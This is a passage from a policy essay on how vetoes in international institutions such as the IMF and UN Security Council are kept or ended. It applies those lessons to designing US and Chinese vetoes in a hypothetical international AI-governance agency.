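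The IMF reviews its members' quotas, which determine most of their votes, at least every five years. But any change needs 85% of the votes, so the United States can block it. When the American share fell towards 20% in the 1970s, members raised the threshold from 80% to 85%, which preserved the American veto. In 2010 they agreed to move about six percentage points of the quotas towards emerging and under-represented economies, then waited five years for the US Congress to approve. The review that ended in 2023 raised every quota by half and left the shares unchanged.

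### Who has to agree?

Whether a veto can be taken back depends more on what happens to it if members fail to agree than on whether a clause sets a date for reviewing it. The table shows what happens in each of the four cases.

| Privilege | What it took to keep it | What it took to end it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN veto | Nothing | An amendment that all five ratify | Unchanged |
| American control of Intelsat | Nothing, though members had to negotiate by a set date | A new treaty, which in practice needed American consent | Reduced in 1973 |
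| Special status of five nuclear powers | A majority in 1995 | A majority for a fixed term in 1995, and no later renewal | Made permanent |
| American veto at the IMF | Nothing | 85% of the votes, and so American consent | Still in place |

Suppose an AI agency has 50 members, and 20 want to keep the two vetoes while 30 want to end them. The vetoes end if they lapse without a majority vote to renew them, which takes 26 votes, but they survive the same split if removing them requires a two-thirds vote, which takes 34. If removal also required American and Chinese consent, the other 48 members could not end the vetoes on their own.

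The same point applies to the G4's offer to wait 15 years before using the veto. If the new permanent members then needed another Charter amendment to use it, any of the original five could block the amendment and leave them without a veto permanently.

### Would the United States and China accept an end date?

An **automatic expiry** might end both vetoes after ten years and let three quarters of the members decide instead. In the simple model of joining, *p*, the chance of being outvoted on something vital, would be zero for ten years and then rise. A government that could then leave the agency would risk less than the rise in *p* suggests, because it could compare *B* with *p* × *L* again and withdraw if it expected to lose by staying. It would worry more if by then it had given up something it could not recover, such as the secrecy of its data centres or a lead over its rival.

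The right to leave would also give the veto-holders a strong position as the date approached. In the ninth year the United States could threaten to withdraw unless the other members renewed its veto, leaving them with the same choice they faced when they founded the agency. They would do better this time only if the United States had come to value the agency more, or if they needed the United States less. The US Senate could also act earlier, by making its approval conditional on leaving when the veto ended. In 1957 it made a similar plan for leaving the IAEA if an unwelcome amendment was adopted.

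**Renewal by majority** every five years would give the other members more influence, because a country that blocked every inspection could expect to lose its veto at the next vote. Neither government would be likely to accept that risk, since members could let China's veto lapse in May and vote in June to halt a training run in Hangzhou. A treaty could reduce the danger by requiring three quarters of members to end the vetoes, delaying the effect for two years, and ending both vetoes at once so that neither rival could lose its veto alone. China might accept those terms if it expected most developing countries to support it. The United States probably would not, because it has far fewer reliable votes in the UN.

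**Criteria-based seats** would give a veto to the two countries with the most compute, based on a new count every three years. A country that fell to third place would lose its veto without a vote. The treaty would have to apply each count automatically. Otherwise a member could block the result, as the IMF's largest member can block the new shares that a review produces. The treaty should also count only compute that the agency's inspectors had seen, so that secret data centres would not help a country qualify.

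The main drawback of tying vetoes to compute is that it would give countries another reason to build data centres, when the agency is meant to restrain a race. A country that closed some of its data centres for safety could even lose its veto to one that had not. Counting only the compute that the treaty permits would help, but members would then argue about how much each should be permitted.

The United States and China would probably find this the easiest of the three to accept, since both can expect to stay in the top two for many years. The other members would gain little at first. But if India, for example, overtook one of them, the veto would pass to India without the overtaken country's consent.
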